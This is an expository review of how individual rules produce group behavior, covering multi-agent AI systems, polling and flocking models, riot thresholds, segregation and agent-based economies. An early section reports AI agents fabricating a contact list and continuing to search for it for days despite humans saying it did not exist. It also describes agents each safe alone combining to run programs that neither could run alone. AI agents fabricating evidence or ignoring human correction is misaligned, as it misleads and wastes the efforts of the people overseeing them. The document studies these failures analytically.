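# Predicting the group behavior of many AI agents from their individual rules

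## How individual rules produce group behavior

Collective behavior is what a group does when its members respond to one another. Starlings turn together as a flock, and drivers who each brake a little cause a traffic jam that none of them wanted. Physicists, biologists and social scientists have studied collective behavior for decades. It now matters for AI too, because companies run many AI agents (programs that choose their own actions to complete a task) side by side and let them read each other's messages and files.

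An *individual rule* here means what one agent does given what it sees. A designer may have written the rule, as with a robot, or an experimenter may have measured it on a trained model. Even when we know the rule that every agent in a group follows, it is difficult to predict what the group will do.

### What a test of one agent leaves out

In a group, what an agent sees depends on the other agents, whereas in a test of a single agent the examiner controls it. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a simulation with hand-written rules in which each cheated agent told four others, chosen at random, and agents punished partners they had heard bad reports about. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that came with relevant gossip fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and punishment almost vanished. Every agent still responded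 to gossip exactly as before, so a test of one agent would have found no change.

Groups can also preserve an error that a single agent would have dropped quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for organisations that deploy agents, describes an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. Every agent that found the file later took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for the list for four days while humans told them it was not there. The report concludes that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so whoever governs such a system has to examine the system as a whole. The episode supports a slightly weaker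 claim, since two of the agents had clearly made mistakes of their own.

Agents that can each be proven safe on their own may still produce unsafe behavior as a group, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) state in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Suppose one agent writes scripts but never runs any, and another runs the scripts it finds but never writes any. Together they can write and run a new program, which neither can do alone.

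### Three meanings of prediction

People often mean different things when they call group behavior predictable or unpredictable. One person may want to predict a single trajectory, meaning what each agent does and when in a particular run. Another may want to predict the typical outcome, such as the size of the majority at the end of most runs. A third may want a bound on all outcomes, meaning a guarantee that no run ever reaches a certain state.

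Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports that a model fitted to groups of language-model agents predicts individual trajectories and approximately reproduces group outcomes, including on questions and communication networks not used in the fitting. This is good evidence that the model can predict how typical groups behave, but it does not guarantee that the model can predict how a rare group will behave.

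Guarantees are much harder to get, even for one agent whose full description is available. Franco and Gershenson prove that if an agent can use unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will ever run a given dangerous program. The question is computable for real agents, which have limited memory and running time, but it is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves all of these in reasonable time. An examiner who can only present situations to the agent and note its next action needs (B + 1)^L + L − 1 questions in the worst case, where L is the number of entries the agent's context can hold and each entry is a number from 0 to B. Ten entries with ten possible values each require just over ten billion questions. These worst-case results rely on agents constructed to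 be difficult, so guarantees may still be possible for simple agents designed to be checked.

### A worked example: each agent polls three others

In a simple model of how individual rules produce group behavior, each agent in a large group holds one of two opinions, A or B. In every round, each agent picks three others at random and adopts the opinion that most of them hold. With probability *e*, it instead chooses A or B by flipping a fair coin.

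An agent's *response function* is the probability that it takes an action, given what its neighbors have done. It is the only property of the agent that affects the group's behavior. At *e* = 0.2, an agent adopts A with probability 0.1 if at most one of its three neighbors holds A, and with probability 0.9 if at least two do.

An *order parameter* is a single number that describes the state of the whole group. Here it is the majority margin *m*, the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero at a tie. The noise level *e* is a *control parameter*, meaning that changing it can shift the group from one kind of behavior to another.

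*Mean-field theory* replaces an agent's actual neighbors with the group's average state. If a share *x* of the group holds A, then at least two of three randomly chosen agents hold A with probability *x*³ + 3*x*²(1 − *x*), or 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Since *x* = (1 + *m*)/2, the agents that follow their polls will have a margin of (3*m* − *m*³)/2. Those that flip coins have a margin of zero on average. The margin in the next round is therefore

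*m*′ = (1 − *e*)(3*m* − *m*³)/2.

A *fixed point* is a group state that these dynamics leave unchanged. It is *stable* if small disturbances die out and *unstable* if they grow. The tie, *m* = 0, is always a fixed point. Near the tie, the cubed term is negligible and each round multiplies the margin by 1.5(1 − *e*), because polling three agents enlarges a small lead by half and the coin flips remove a fraction *e* of the result. The two effects balance at *e* = 1/3. A small lead grows when *e* is below this value, making the tie unstable, and dies out when *e* is above it, making the tie stable.

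Below the threshold the lead grows until it reaches another fixed point. Setting *m*′ = *m* and dividing by *m* gives

*m*\*² = 3 − 2/(1 − *e*).

The margin settles at about 0.71 when *e* is 0.2, a split of roughly 85 to 15. It settles at 0.38 when *e* is 0.3, and above 1/3 only the tie remains. Physicists call this a *continuous transition* because the order parameter (the margin) grows smoothly from zero as the control parameter (*e*) falls below the threshold.

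Even a continuous transition can surprise someone who watches only single agents. An agent goes against the majority of its poll 16 percent of the time at *e* = 0.32 and 17.5 percent of the time at *e* = 0.35. That difference would seem unimportant in most tests, but a group at *e* = 0.32 keeps a lasting majority of about 62 to 38, while a group at *e* = 0.35 has no lasting majority.

Other versions of this model have the same threshold. *The impact of social noise on the majority rule model* (Muslim, Mulya and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which three randomly chosen agents update together. It derives the same threshold and the same formula for the margin, which closely matched simulations with 10,000 agents. *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise* (D'Amore and Ziccardi, 2021) puts the noise into each message instead of each decision. The threshold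 is again 1/3, but the majority is larger, about 0.88 at a noise level of 0.2, because one garbled message out of three often doesn't change the agent's decision.

The example also shows how the meanings of prediction differ. If a large group starts at an exact tie with *e* = 0.2, its margin will almost certainly reach about 0.71 in size, but we can't predict from the rules whether A or B will win, because early coin flips decide that. No useful bound holds for every run. Even if 25 agents all hold A, there is a 10⁻²⁵ chance that all of them switch to B in the next round. That chance is negligible in practice, but it means any useful guarantee about this group must include a probability.

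### When the coin favors one side

Now let the coin land on A with probability (1 + *b*)/2, so that *b* = 0 is a fair coin and *b* = 1 always gives A. The bias adds *e*·*b* to the margin in each round:

*m*′ = (1 − *e*)(3*m* − *m*³)/2 + *e*·*b*.

*Susceptibility* is how strongly the group's state responds to a small change in its members or conditions. In this model, a very small bias *b* produces a margin of about 2*b* at *e* = 0.5, 4*b* at *e* = 0.4 and 14*b* at *e* = 0.35. The response grows without limit as *e* falls toward 1/3, which is one reason to hope for warning signs before a transition. Muslim and colleagues compute susceptibility from the group's fluctuations, as the number of agents times the variance of the margin.

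Below the threshold, bias does something more drastic. Keep *e* at 0.2 and start with a majority for B, at *m* = −0.71. As *b* rises, that majority shrinks slowly, to −0.57 when *b* is 0.2. At about *b* = 0.27, when the coin lands on A 64 percent of the time, the margin has reached −0.41. A little more bias and the fixed point on B's side no longer exists. The group moves to the only one left, at +0.82. This is an *abrupt* or *discontinuous transition*, in which the order parameter jumps from one value to another at a threshold. (For flocking particles, which of the two kinds of transition occurs was long in dispute.)

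A *tipping point* is the value of a control parameter or a starting condition beyond which the group ends in a different state. The bias of 0.27 is a tipping point of the control parameter. At *b* = 0.2, the starting condition also has a tipping point, an unstable fixed point at *m* = −0.22. With identical agents, a group that starts with 38 percent holding A settles into a majority for B, while one that starts with 40 percent settles into a majority for A.

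Once the group has jumped, lowering the bias back to 0.2 does not return it to B. The margin falls only to +0.79, and with a fair coin it is still +0.71. Returning the group to B would require biasing the coin toward B by more than 0.27. Because of this dependence on history, called *hysteresis*, reversing a bad update to a group of agents may not be enough to restore its earlier behavior.

Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models*, proved that there is a threshold in the extreme case, where the coin always lands on the same side. For agents that poll three others and all start with the opinion opposite to the coin's, the threshold is *e* = 1/9. Just below it, about three quarters of the agents still hold their original opinion. Above it, that opinion loses its majority within a fixed number of rounds, however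 large the group. The majority can withstand a weak bias because polling three agents enlarges its lead. If each agent polls only one other, the lead isn't enlarged, so there is no threshold and a biased coin of any strength quickly overturns the majority.

### Finite groups and missing neighbors

Mean-field formulas describe the limit of a very large group. A *finite-size effect* is a difference between a small group and that limit. At *e* = 0.4 the formula predicts a tie, but chance typically produces a margin of about 0.3 either way among 25 agents, compared with about 0.02 among 10,000. An experimenter with 25 agents could easily report a majority that would not exist in a much larger group. Small groups also make a sudden change at a threshold look gradual.

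Chance also makes some stable states temporary. A *metastable state* lasts a long time, but a rare fluctuation can end it. When the coin always lands on one side, a finite group will certainly become unanimous on that side, because sooner or later every agent will flip the coin in the same round. Yet Cruciani and colleagues show that below the threshold of 1/9, the opposing majority very probably lasts for more rounds than any fixed power of the number of agents, so the final outcome is a poor guide to what anyone would observe. For the fair coin, d'Amore and Ziccardi proved that the margin stays close to its predicted value for a number of rounds that grows as a power of the group's size. They add that the group eventually switches to the opposite majority, which mean-field arguments do not predict.

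Mean-field theory also ignores who is connected to whom. Muslim and colleagues found that the threshold falls from 1/3 to about 0.245 on a network in which a few agents have very many connections. On a one-dimensional line there is no transition. Wu and Xiao found that, under the same update rule, agents that sampled the whole population reached consensus at every group size, while agents on a ring that sampled only their neighbors froze into separate blocks of opinion in groups of about 30 or more. The omission does less harm where each agent has many possible contacts. The proof by Cruciani and colleagues covers any network in which the least-connected agent's number of connections grows faster than the logarithm of the group's size.

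Correlations between agents' opinions cause a related error. If two of the three agents in a poll copied their opinion from the same agent, the poll contains only two independent votes. Whether agents remember their own opinion also matters. In a variant of the polling rule, an agent polls two others and keeps its opinion unless both disagree with it. D'Amore and Ziccardi note that, without noise, this variant and the three-poll rule produce the same expected change in each round, but that their actual behavior differs substantially.

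### Measuring the rule of a language-model agent

A *language-model agent* is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that is prompted to make decisions or take actions, often after seeing what other agents did. Its response function isn't given, as it was in the worked example. Researchers have to measure it, because nobody wrote it down and nobody can yet work it out from the billions of numbers inside the model.

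Repeated queries avoid this problem. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) described a social situation in a prompt and asked the model for a yes or no, repeating the query 200 times for each situation because the model's answers are partly random. The fraction of yes answers estimates one value of the response function. These estimates also apply to agents in a group, because the agents had no memory between queries and could respond only to the prompt. The same prompt therefore gives the same probabilities whether the other agents are real or only described. People, by contrast, may act differently in a laboratory than outside it, and one person can't give 200 independent answers to the same question.

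Even 200 answers can be too few near a threshold. Suppose a model follows the three-poll rule with *e* = 0.3. It answers B 15 percent of the time when shown three agents that all hold A, and 200 queries measure that rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Within one standard error, the estimate of *e* ranges from 0.25 to 0.35, and the predicted margin falls from 0.58 to zero across that range. The rule can also change after the measurement. In a test by Wu and Xiao, a commercial model decided whether to give something to a partner it knew nothing about. The rate at which it gave rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name stayed the same.

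## Flocking particles and the dispute over their transition

In the polling example, each agent sampled the whole group at random. Agents that move through space respond only to their neighbors, and those neighbors change as the agents move. The best-studied example is the Vicsek model, a 1995 simulation of flocking. Physicists knew its one-line rule exactly, yet they argued for about a decade over whether its transition was continuous or abrupt.

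### The rule

The model had a forerunner in computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), Craig Reynolds described simulated birds called *boids*. Each boid steered away from neighbors that were too close, matched its neighbors' velocity and moved toward their center. The boids flew like a real flock, without a leader or a script. Reynolds wanted convincing animation and did not study how much disturbance a flock could take before it fell apart.

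Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*, kept only the matching of directions and added noise. In their model, *N* particles move at constant speed *v* in a square box of side *L*. A particle that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. At each step, particle *i* takes the new direction

*θ*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = ⟨*θ*(*t*)⟩ + Δ*θ*ᵢ.

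Here ⟨*θ*(*t*)⟩ is the direction of the average velocity of all particles within distance 1 of particle *i*, including *i* itself, and Δ*θ*ᵢ is a random error drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero. The noise level *η* is the width of that range as a fraction of the full circle. At *η* = 0 particles copy the average direction exactly, and at *η* = 1 they move at random.

The order parameter is the length of the average velocity divided by the speed:

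*φ* = |**v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v**_N| / (*N v*).

It equals 1 when all particles move the same way and is close to zero when their directions are random. The main control parameters are the noise level and the density, *N*/*L*².

### From continuous to abrupt

Vicsek and colleagues simulated groups of 40 to 10,000 particles at a speed of 0.03. As they lowered the noise below a threshold, *φ* rose smoothly from near zero, roughly as the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.45, compared with 0.5 in the polling model. In larger groups, the data followed this formula over a wider range of noise levels. They concluded that the transition was continuous and that "only an extremely unusual crossover could change this tendency".

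In *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (2004), Grégoire and Chaté reached the opposite conclusion. In the 1995 model, a particle works out the average direction perfectly but makes an error in following it, which is called *angular noise*. Grégoire and Chaté first moved the errors to the particle's perception of each neighbor, which gives *vectorial noise*. These errors have less effect when the neighbors agree, so order helps sustain itself. In a group of about 2,000 particles, *φ* jumped under vectorial noise but still changed smoothly under angular noise. They then simulated the original rule with much larger groups and found that its transition was abrupt too.

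Since averages can hide a jump in a finite group, Grégoire and Chaté also looked at how *φ* was distributed over time. With about 33,000 particles near the threshold, the distribution had two separate peaks, because the group was either flocking or not and spent little time in between. A continuous transition would produce a single peak that moves gradually.

They also used the *Binder cumulant*, which compares two averages over time:

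*G* = 1 − ⟨*φ*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*φ*²⟩²).

*G* is about 2/3 in a steady flock and 1/3 in a disordered group. If a group flocks for a fraction *p* of the time, always with the same value of *φ*, and has *φ* near zero otherwise, the ratio ⟨*φ*⁴⟩/⟨*φ*²⟩² is 1/*p*. *G* is then 1 − 1/(3*p*), which is negative when *p* is below 1/3. A dip below zero near the threshold is therefore a sign that the group is switching between two states. Grégoire and Chaté saw this dip in the original model only as they made the box larger.

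In the large simulations, but not the small ones, the particles also gathered into dense bands when the noise was just below the threshold. The particles in each band moved together through a sparse background of others wandering at random.

Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues (2007), in *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*, measured how large a group has to be before the jump appears. At density 2 and speed 0.5, they needed a box about 128 units wide, which holds about 33,000 particles, three times the largest group of 1995. Bands appeared only in boxes of about that size or larger, because a band has a definite width and does not fit in a smaller box. In a box twice as wide, *φ* switched suddenly between low and high values.

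### The replies

Aldana and colleagues argued in *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* that the kind of transition depends on how noise enters the model. They studied networks in which each agent follows randomly chosen others, and found a continuous transition for angular noise. Chaté and colleagues accepted this analysis but denied that it applied to flocks. Random neighbors correspond at best to particles so fast that they mix completely between steps, which is again the mean-field assumption and removes the bands.

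Vicsek's group replied that the transition was still continuous at low speeds, because slow particles spread out equally in all directions. Chaté and colleagues explained this spreading more simply, arguing that lowering the speed at a fixed noise level takes the group across the threshold into disorder, where particles naturally spread this way.

Aldana, Larralde and Vázquez (2009), in *On the Emergence of Collective Order in Swarming Systems*, showed that the transition remained smooth with 131,044 particles when each moved only 0.03 units per step. Their simulations also suggested that the jump was an artifact of boxes whose opposite sides connect. Chaté and colleagues had already seen bands in boxes with two reflecting walls, although they used vectorial noise.

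The result for slow particles could not settle the dispute, because both sides could expect a smooth curve from a group of the size tested. Chaté and colleagues had found that the box size needed to see the jump rises steeply as the speed falls. They had followed the jump down to a speed of 0.05, below which the simulations required too much computation. Their claim that the original model has an abrupt transition at its original speed was therefore a well-supported extrapolation.

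### A gas, a liquid and the bands between them

Solon, Chaté and Tailleur (2014), in *From Phase to Micro-Phase Separation in Flocking Models*, explained the bands by comparing the flock to a condensing vapor. The particles form a disordered gas at low density or high noise, and a uniform flock, corresponding to the liquid, at high density or low noise. In between, bands of liquid travel through the gas. Adding particles to a box in this middle range produces more bands but barely changes the shape of each band or the density of the gas.

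The comparison also predicts hysteresis, and Solon and colleagues found it in the original two-dimensional model with angular noise. When they slowly raised the density in a box 400 units wide, the average velocity jumped as the first band formed. When they lowered the density again, the band vanished at a lower density than the one at which it had formed.

On this account, the jump in *φ* comes from a single band, which contains an ever smaller share of the particles as the group grows. In the limit of an infinite group, *φ* therefore falls continuously to zero. The curve is smooth in small groups because no band fits, it jumps in groups large enough for one band, and the jump shrinks again in much larger groups. The arrangement of particles in space does change suddenly, but *φ* can't show this because it averages over the whole box. Someone who looked only at *φ* in a huge system, and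 not at the bands or the hysteresis, might have sided with the 1995 paper for the wrong reason.

Vicsek and colleagues knew the exact rule, compared several group sizes and extrapolated a clear trend, but they misjudged the kind of transition because their groups were too small. The only lengths in the rule are the radius of 1 and the even shorter distance a particle moves in one step, so the rule gives no reason to expect that a box 50 units wide is too small. Extrapolating from small groups is even riskier for AI agents, because researchers have to estimate the agents' rules from samples.

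### What symmetry can predict

Physicists can predict some properties of flocks without simulating the rule at all. John Toner and Yuhai Tu did so in *Long-Range Order in a Two-Dimensional Dynamical XY Model* (1995). They treated the flock as a fluid with a density and a velocity at every point. They then wrote down the simplest terms that are consistent with two facts: no direction in space is special, and particles neither appear nor disappear. The equation for the velocity begins

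∂**v**/∂*t* + *λ*(**v**·∇)**v** = *a***v** − *b*|**v**|²**v** + …,

where the dots stand for further terms, including pressure, a kind of viscosity and noise. If *a* is negative, collective motion dies out. If *a* is positive, the fluid settles at a speed of √(*a*/*b*) in a direction that chance decides. In an ordinary fluid *λ* has to be 1, because the laws of motion look the same to an observer who drifts along with the fluid. A flock moves relative to the ground or the air, so *λ* can take other values.

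From these equations, Toner and Tu concluded that a two-dimensional flock can keep a common direction over any distance. This surprised physicists because a well-known theorem rules this out in thermal equilibrium for particles that align with their neighbors but stay in place. The theory also predicts unusually large variations in density. In an ordinary gas, the number of particles in a region that holds *n* on average varies by about √*n*. Chaté and colleagues measured variations that grew roughly as *n*^0.8 in uniform flocks. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,600 particles instead of 100.

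Symmetry determines which terms can appear, but the values of *a*, *b*, *λ* and the other coefficients depend on the individual rule. Without those values, the theory can't predict the noise level at which a flock forms. Physicists have derived approximate values from the rule, but only by adding assumptions about how particles meet.

A simplified choice of coefficients helps explain why the early conclusion seemed right. Solon and colleagues set *a* equal to the local density minus a threshold density. If the density stays uniform, order grows smoothly from zero once the density passes the threshold, as in the polling model. But the uniform flock is unstable close to the threshold, because slightly denser regions become more ordered and their particles then move together. In one example with a threshold density of 1, the uniform flock is unstable up to a density of about 1.25, and solutions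 with bands exist from about 0.81 to 1.74. Bands can therefore exist below the threshold, where the disordered gas is also stable, which makes hysteresis possible.

The same equations can produce either many narrow bands or one large block of liquid, depending on the starting condition. In the Vicsek model, large blocks eventually break up into bands. Solon and colleagues reproduced this only after adding random noise to the equations, because the original equations described only averages and left out the fluctuations that determine which pattern forms.

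### Flocks that only seem stable

A single small obstacle can disrupt a uniform flock, which most physicists until recently assumed was stable once it had formed. In *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock*, Codina, Mahault and colleagues (2021) placed one fixed disk, 22 units wide, among about two million particles in a box 1,024 units wide. The disk repeatedly reversed the direction of the entire flock. Each reversal started when a dense clump of particles formed at the disk and moved against the flow. The particles it met joined it, and the clump grew into a band that swept through the box. In a box four times as wide, the bands kept colliding and creating new ones, and the uniform flock almost never returned.

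Codina and colleagues also inserted clumps of particles that moved against the flow. Below a certain noise level, the flock absorbed every clump, however dense, so flocks are vulnerable in only part of the range of conditions where they form. The standard Toner-Tu equations failed to predict this vulnerability, since no inserted clump could reverse the flock in simulations of them. A set of equations that tracks more than the average direction at each point did produce reversals.

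Flocks whose particles can move in only two opposite directions are more fragile. Benvegnen, Granek and colleagues (2023), in *Metastability of Discrete-Symmetry Flocks*, found that a large enough droplet of opposing particles grows at every noise level they tested. Such droplets also form by chance. The average time until one reverses the flock was inversely proportional to the square of the box's width, so doubling the width cut the time to a quarter, because a larger box has more places for a droplet to start. In the polling model, by contrast, metastable majorities last longer in larger groups. A small group of two-way particles can therefore look stable for an entire experiment when a large one would soon break down. In *Motility-Induced Pinning in Flocking System with Discrete Symmetry* (2024), a simulation on a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 sites began in perfect order and ended as a changing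 patchwork of droplets.

*How Continuous Symmetry Stabilizes the Ordered Phase of Polar Flocks* (Granek, Chaté and colleagues, 2026) explains why the freedom to turn in any direction protects a flock at low noise. At the front of an opposing droplet, the average direction changes from forward to backward. If particles can move only forward or backward, the average must pass through zero there, but if they can turn, some of them align sideways. This sideways motion tears the droplet apart if it grows faster than the front moves away from it. The paper derives this condition for a simplified model on a grid, and its simulations agree with it. Whether the group's order can last therefore depends on which directions the individual rule lets a particle take.

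In October 2026 Duan, Chaté and colleagues, in *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model*, mapped the vulnerable region for the Vicsek model itself. Their largest box measured 38,400 by 9,600 units and held about 440 million particles at a density of 1.2. They inserted about 160,000 opposing particles, or 0.04 percent of the group, and the resulting droplet expanded at a steady rate. They measured noise by *D*, which sets how quickly a lone particle loses its direction. For densities *ρ* above about 0.6, a simple formula describes the limit below which every droplet dies out:

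*D* = *ρ* / (6.2 + 5.7*ρ*).

At a density of 1.2, the limit is about 0.09. The flock with the growing droplet had a noise level of 0.15 and would have seemed stable to anyone who had not disturbed it.

Duan and colleagues also revised the 2014 picture of the bands. In very large boxes, bands can coexist with a large region of uniform flock, and at strong noise this region disappears and re-forms irregularly. The companion paper, *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model* (2026), shows that the same conditions can produce different patterns. In one set of 24 runs from random starts, one run formed lanes of bands moving in opposite directions, while the others formed parallel or crossing bands. Such patterns can last up to 100 million steps, so in practice the rule, density and noise level don't determine which pattern an observer will see.

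Opposing droplets can also destroy at least some of these patterns. If they can destroy all of them, the whole region of bands is disordered in the limit of an infinite group. Duan and colleagues could not determine whether they can, so 31 years after the model appeared, physicists still do not know its full behavior in that limit.

### What mathematicians have proved

Any simulation may turn out to have been too small, but a theorem can cover groups of every size. Mathematicians have proved several theorems about flocking, usually by leaving out the noise. In *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (2003), Ali Jadbabaie, Jie Lin and Stephen Morse proved that under a noise-free version of Vicsek's rule, all particles end up moving in the same direction if they remain linked, directly or through others, often enough. Whether they remain linked depends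 on how they move, so the theorem does not guarantee flocking from the rule alone.

Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale removed this condition in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks* (2007) by letting every agent influence every other, however far away. Each agent changes its velocity according to

d**v**ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *K*(**v**ⱼ − **v**ᵢ) / (1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²)^*β*,

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between agents *i* and *j*, *K* is the strength of the influence, and *β* sets how quickly it weakens with distance. Cucker and Smale proved that if *β* is less than 1/2, the agents always flock. Their velocities become equal and the distances between them stay bounded, whatever the number of agents and wherever they start. If *β* is greater than 1/2, the theorem guarantees flocking only when the agents start close enough together with similar enough velocities.

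Two agents moving apart on a line show where the 1/2 comes from. Let *r* be their distance and *u* the speed at which they separate, and choose *K* so that d*u*/d*t* = −*u*/(1 + *r*²)^*β*. Since *u* is also d*r*/d*t*, dividing by it gives

d*u*/d*r* = −1/(1 + *r*²)^*β*.

The speed the agents lose is therefore the area under the curve of influence against distance. At long range the influence falls as 1/*r*^(2*β*). If *β* is 1/2 or less, the total area is infinite, so the agents will stop separating however fast they started. If *β* = 1 and they start at the same point, the total area is π/2, or about 1.57. Agents that start separating at a speed of 1.5 end up about 14 units apart and stay there. At 1.6 they never align and drift apart forever at a speed of about 0.03. The tipping point is a starting speed of π/2, which here can be derived exactly from the individual rule.

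A guarantee that a group will settle can be useless if settling takes too long. In *The Convergence of Bird Flocking* (2009), Bernard Chazelle studied birds that repeatedly average their velocities with those of neighbors within a fixed radius. He proved that the flock stops breaking apart, and each bird settles on a direction, within a time that grows at most exponentially with the number of birds. Which birds are neighbors can keep changing for far longer, because two groups flying in almost the same direction may take very long to meet. Chazelle's bound on the time until these changes stop is a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows as the logarithm of the number of birds. A tower of four twos equals 65,536, and a tower of five is a number with almost 20,000 digits.

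Chazelle also proved that some starting positions take this long, so no better bound can hold for all of them. As in the worst-case results on checking a single agent, these cases are specially constructed, and an ordinary flock may settle much sooner. For some other kinds of agents, no algorithm can decide in general whether groups of every size will behave as intended, as a later section explains.

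## Agent-based models of riots, neighborhoods and economies

When no theorem applies to a group, researchers can use *agent-based modeling*, which means writing the individual rules into a computer program, running it and seeing what the group does. The flocking simulations were agent-based models whose rules physicists had chosen themselves. Social scientists who model crowds, cities and economies have to guess how people act, so they need to know which results depend on their guesses.

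### Two crowds with almost the same members

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A hundred people stand in a square, and each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Each person's response function is a step function, with the probability of joining equal to zero below the threshold and one at or above it.

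The first crowd has 100 people, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. The second crowd is identical except that the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot stops. The average threshold differs only slightly between the crowds, at 49.50 in the first and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter observed that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

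The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *r*. If a share *r*(*t*) is rioting now, the share in the next step is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the riot stops growing at a fixed point, where *r* = *F*(*r*).

Granovetter applied this formula to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to six, then jumps to nearly 100. At this tipping point, the low fixed point merges with an unstable one and both disappear, just as the majority for B disappeared in the polling model when the coin became too biased. Because the average threshold stays at 25 throughout, predicting the jump requires a very precise measurement of the full distribution.

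Even perfect knowledge of a city's population would not be enough to predict what a particular crowd will do. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds from 0 to 99 percent are equally common. He calculated that 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. About half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

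Social ties matter too. In simulations where people gave extra weight to what their friends did, the first crowd's usual result fell from 100 rioters to one. (A later section covers thresholds on networks.)

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the group more predictable. For example, if anyone in Granovetter's second crowd joins the first rioter by chance, there are two rioters, which is enough to set off everyone else. Both crowds then end up rioting, despite the second crowd's missing threshold.

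### Mild preferences and separated neighborhoods

A group can also end up in a state far more extreme than any member wants. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on a board of 208 squares. Each counter represented a person who wanted at least half of their neighbors, on the eight surrounding squares, to be of their own kind. Schelling moved each discontented person's counter by hand to the nearest empty square that met this demand, and continued until everyone was content.

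His order parameter, the average share of neighbors of the same kind, began at about 50 percent, as expected from a random arrangement. It ended slightly above 80 percent in one run and at about 90 percent in another that differed only in the order of the moves. The moves did not lead to a checkerboard pattern, although its even mix would have satisfied everyone. When a counter moves, its old neighbors of the same kind lose a like neighbor, and any counters of the other kind next to its new position gain an unlike one. Some of these counters become discontented and move in turn.

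When counters needed only about a third of their neighbors to be like them, the separation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbors for every unlike one. When they needed half, the ratio was above four to one. Schelling concluded that separation rises rapidly as the required share goes from 35 to 50 percent. His few small boards can't show whether it rises smoothly or jumps, especially since a counter with eight neighbors needs four like itself at any required share between 38 and 50 percent. Mathematical proof came slowly. Brian Hayes wrote in American Scientist (2013) that, despite dozens of simulated variants, it had long been unclear how separation depends on the required share, or even whether the model always settles.

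An observer can also infer little about what the members want from the final pattern. In another run, the rule for each counter required three neighbors of its own kind and ignored the number of the other kind. The average share of like neighbors still reached 75 percent. The model also does not explain how American cities became segregated. Schelling deliberately left out organized discrimination and differences in income. In the note *The Schelling Model* (2012), Cosma Shalizi called the model beautiful but denied that it had anything to do with the actual origins of racial segregation in those cities.

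### Mapping an economy instead of forecasting it

An economic model needs many more rules than a model of a riot. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, studied a simulated economy called Mark I, in which firms hire, fire, borrow and set prices by rules of thumb. Even a simple version has ten parameters. Gualdi and colleagues asked which kinds of long-run behavior the model can produce and which parameter values lead to each, rather than trying to forecast the path of unemployment.

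Physicists record the answer to such a question in a *phase diagram*. The phase diagram of water shows the temperatures and pressures at which it is solid, liquid or gas. A small change in temperature has little effect well inside one of these regions, but near a boundary it can melt ice or boil water.

Mark I has such a boundary. As Gualdi and colleagues raised the central bank's interest rate, unemployment stayed low until the rate reached about 2.1 percent, then jumped to nearly 100 percent. The rules did not specify this threshold. To find the cause, they built a simpler model, Mark 0. When a firm in Mark 0 produces less than its customers want, it hires enough workers to close a fraction *η*₊ of the gap. When it produces too much, it fires enough to close a fraction *η*₋. The control parameter is the ratio *R* = *η*₊/*η*₋. Expensive loans lower this ratio in Mark I because they slow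 hiring but not firing.

Firms keep adjusting their prices by random amounts, so each firm sometimes has too many customers and sometimes too few. If firms fire much more readily than they hire, these ups and downs gradually reduce employment. Workers then have less to spend, demand falls, and the economy collapses. When firms can borrow without limit, unemployment jumps from zero to 100 percent as *R* falls below a critical value. Gualdi and colleagues derived an approximate formula for it:

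*R*_c ≈ 1 − *γ*(2 + *β*)² / (2(1 + *β*)).

Here *γ* is the largest fraction by which a firm changes its price in one step, and *β* measures how strongly customers prefer cheaper firms. For *γ* = 0.1 and *β* = 2, the critical ratio is about 0.73. The formula agreed well with simulations in which firms hired and fired slowly.

A version with one firm representing all firms collapses in much the same way, so this transition does not depend on having many different firms, but other behavior does. When Gualdi and colleagues limited how much debt a firm could have, the region of full employment split into three. A high limit still gave full employment, and a low limit left some people permanently unemployed. An intermediate limit gave high employment most of the time, interrupted by sudden crises. Firms' debts rose together until some firms went bankrupt. Households bore much of the cost and spent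 less, which bankrupted more firms. Most firms then restarted with healthy finances at about the same time, and their debts began to rise together again.

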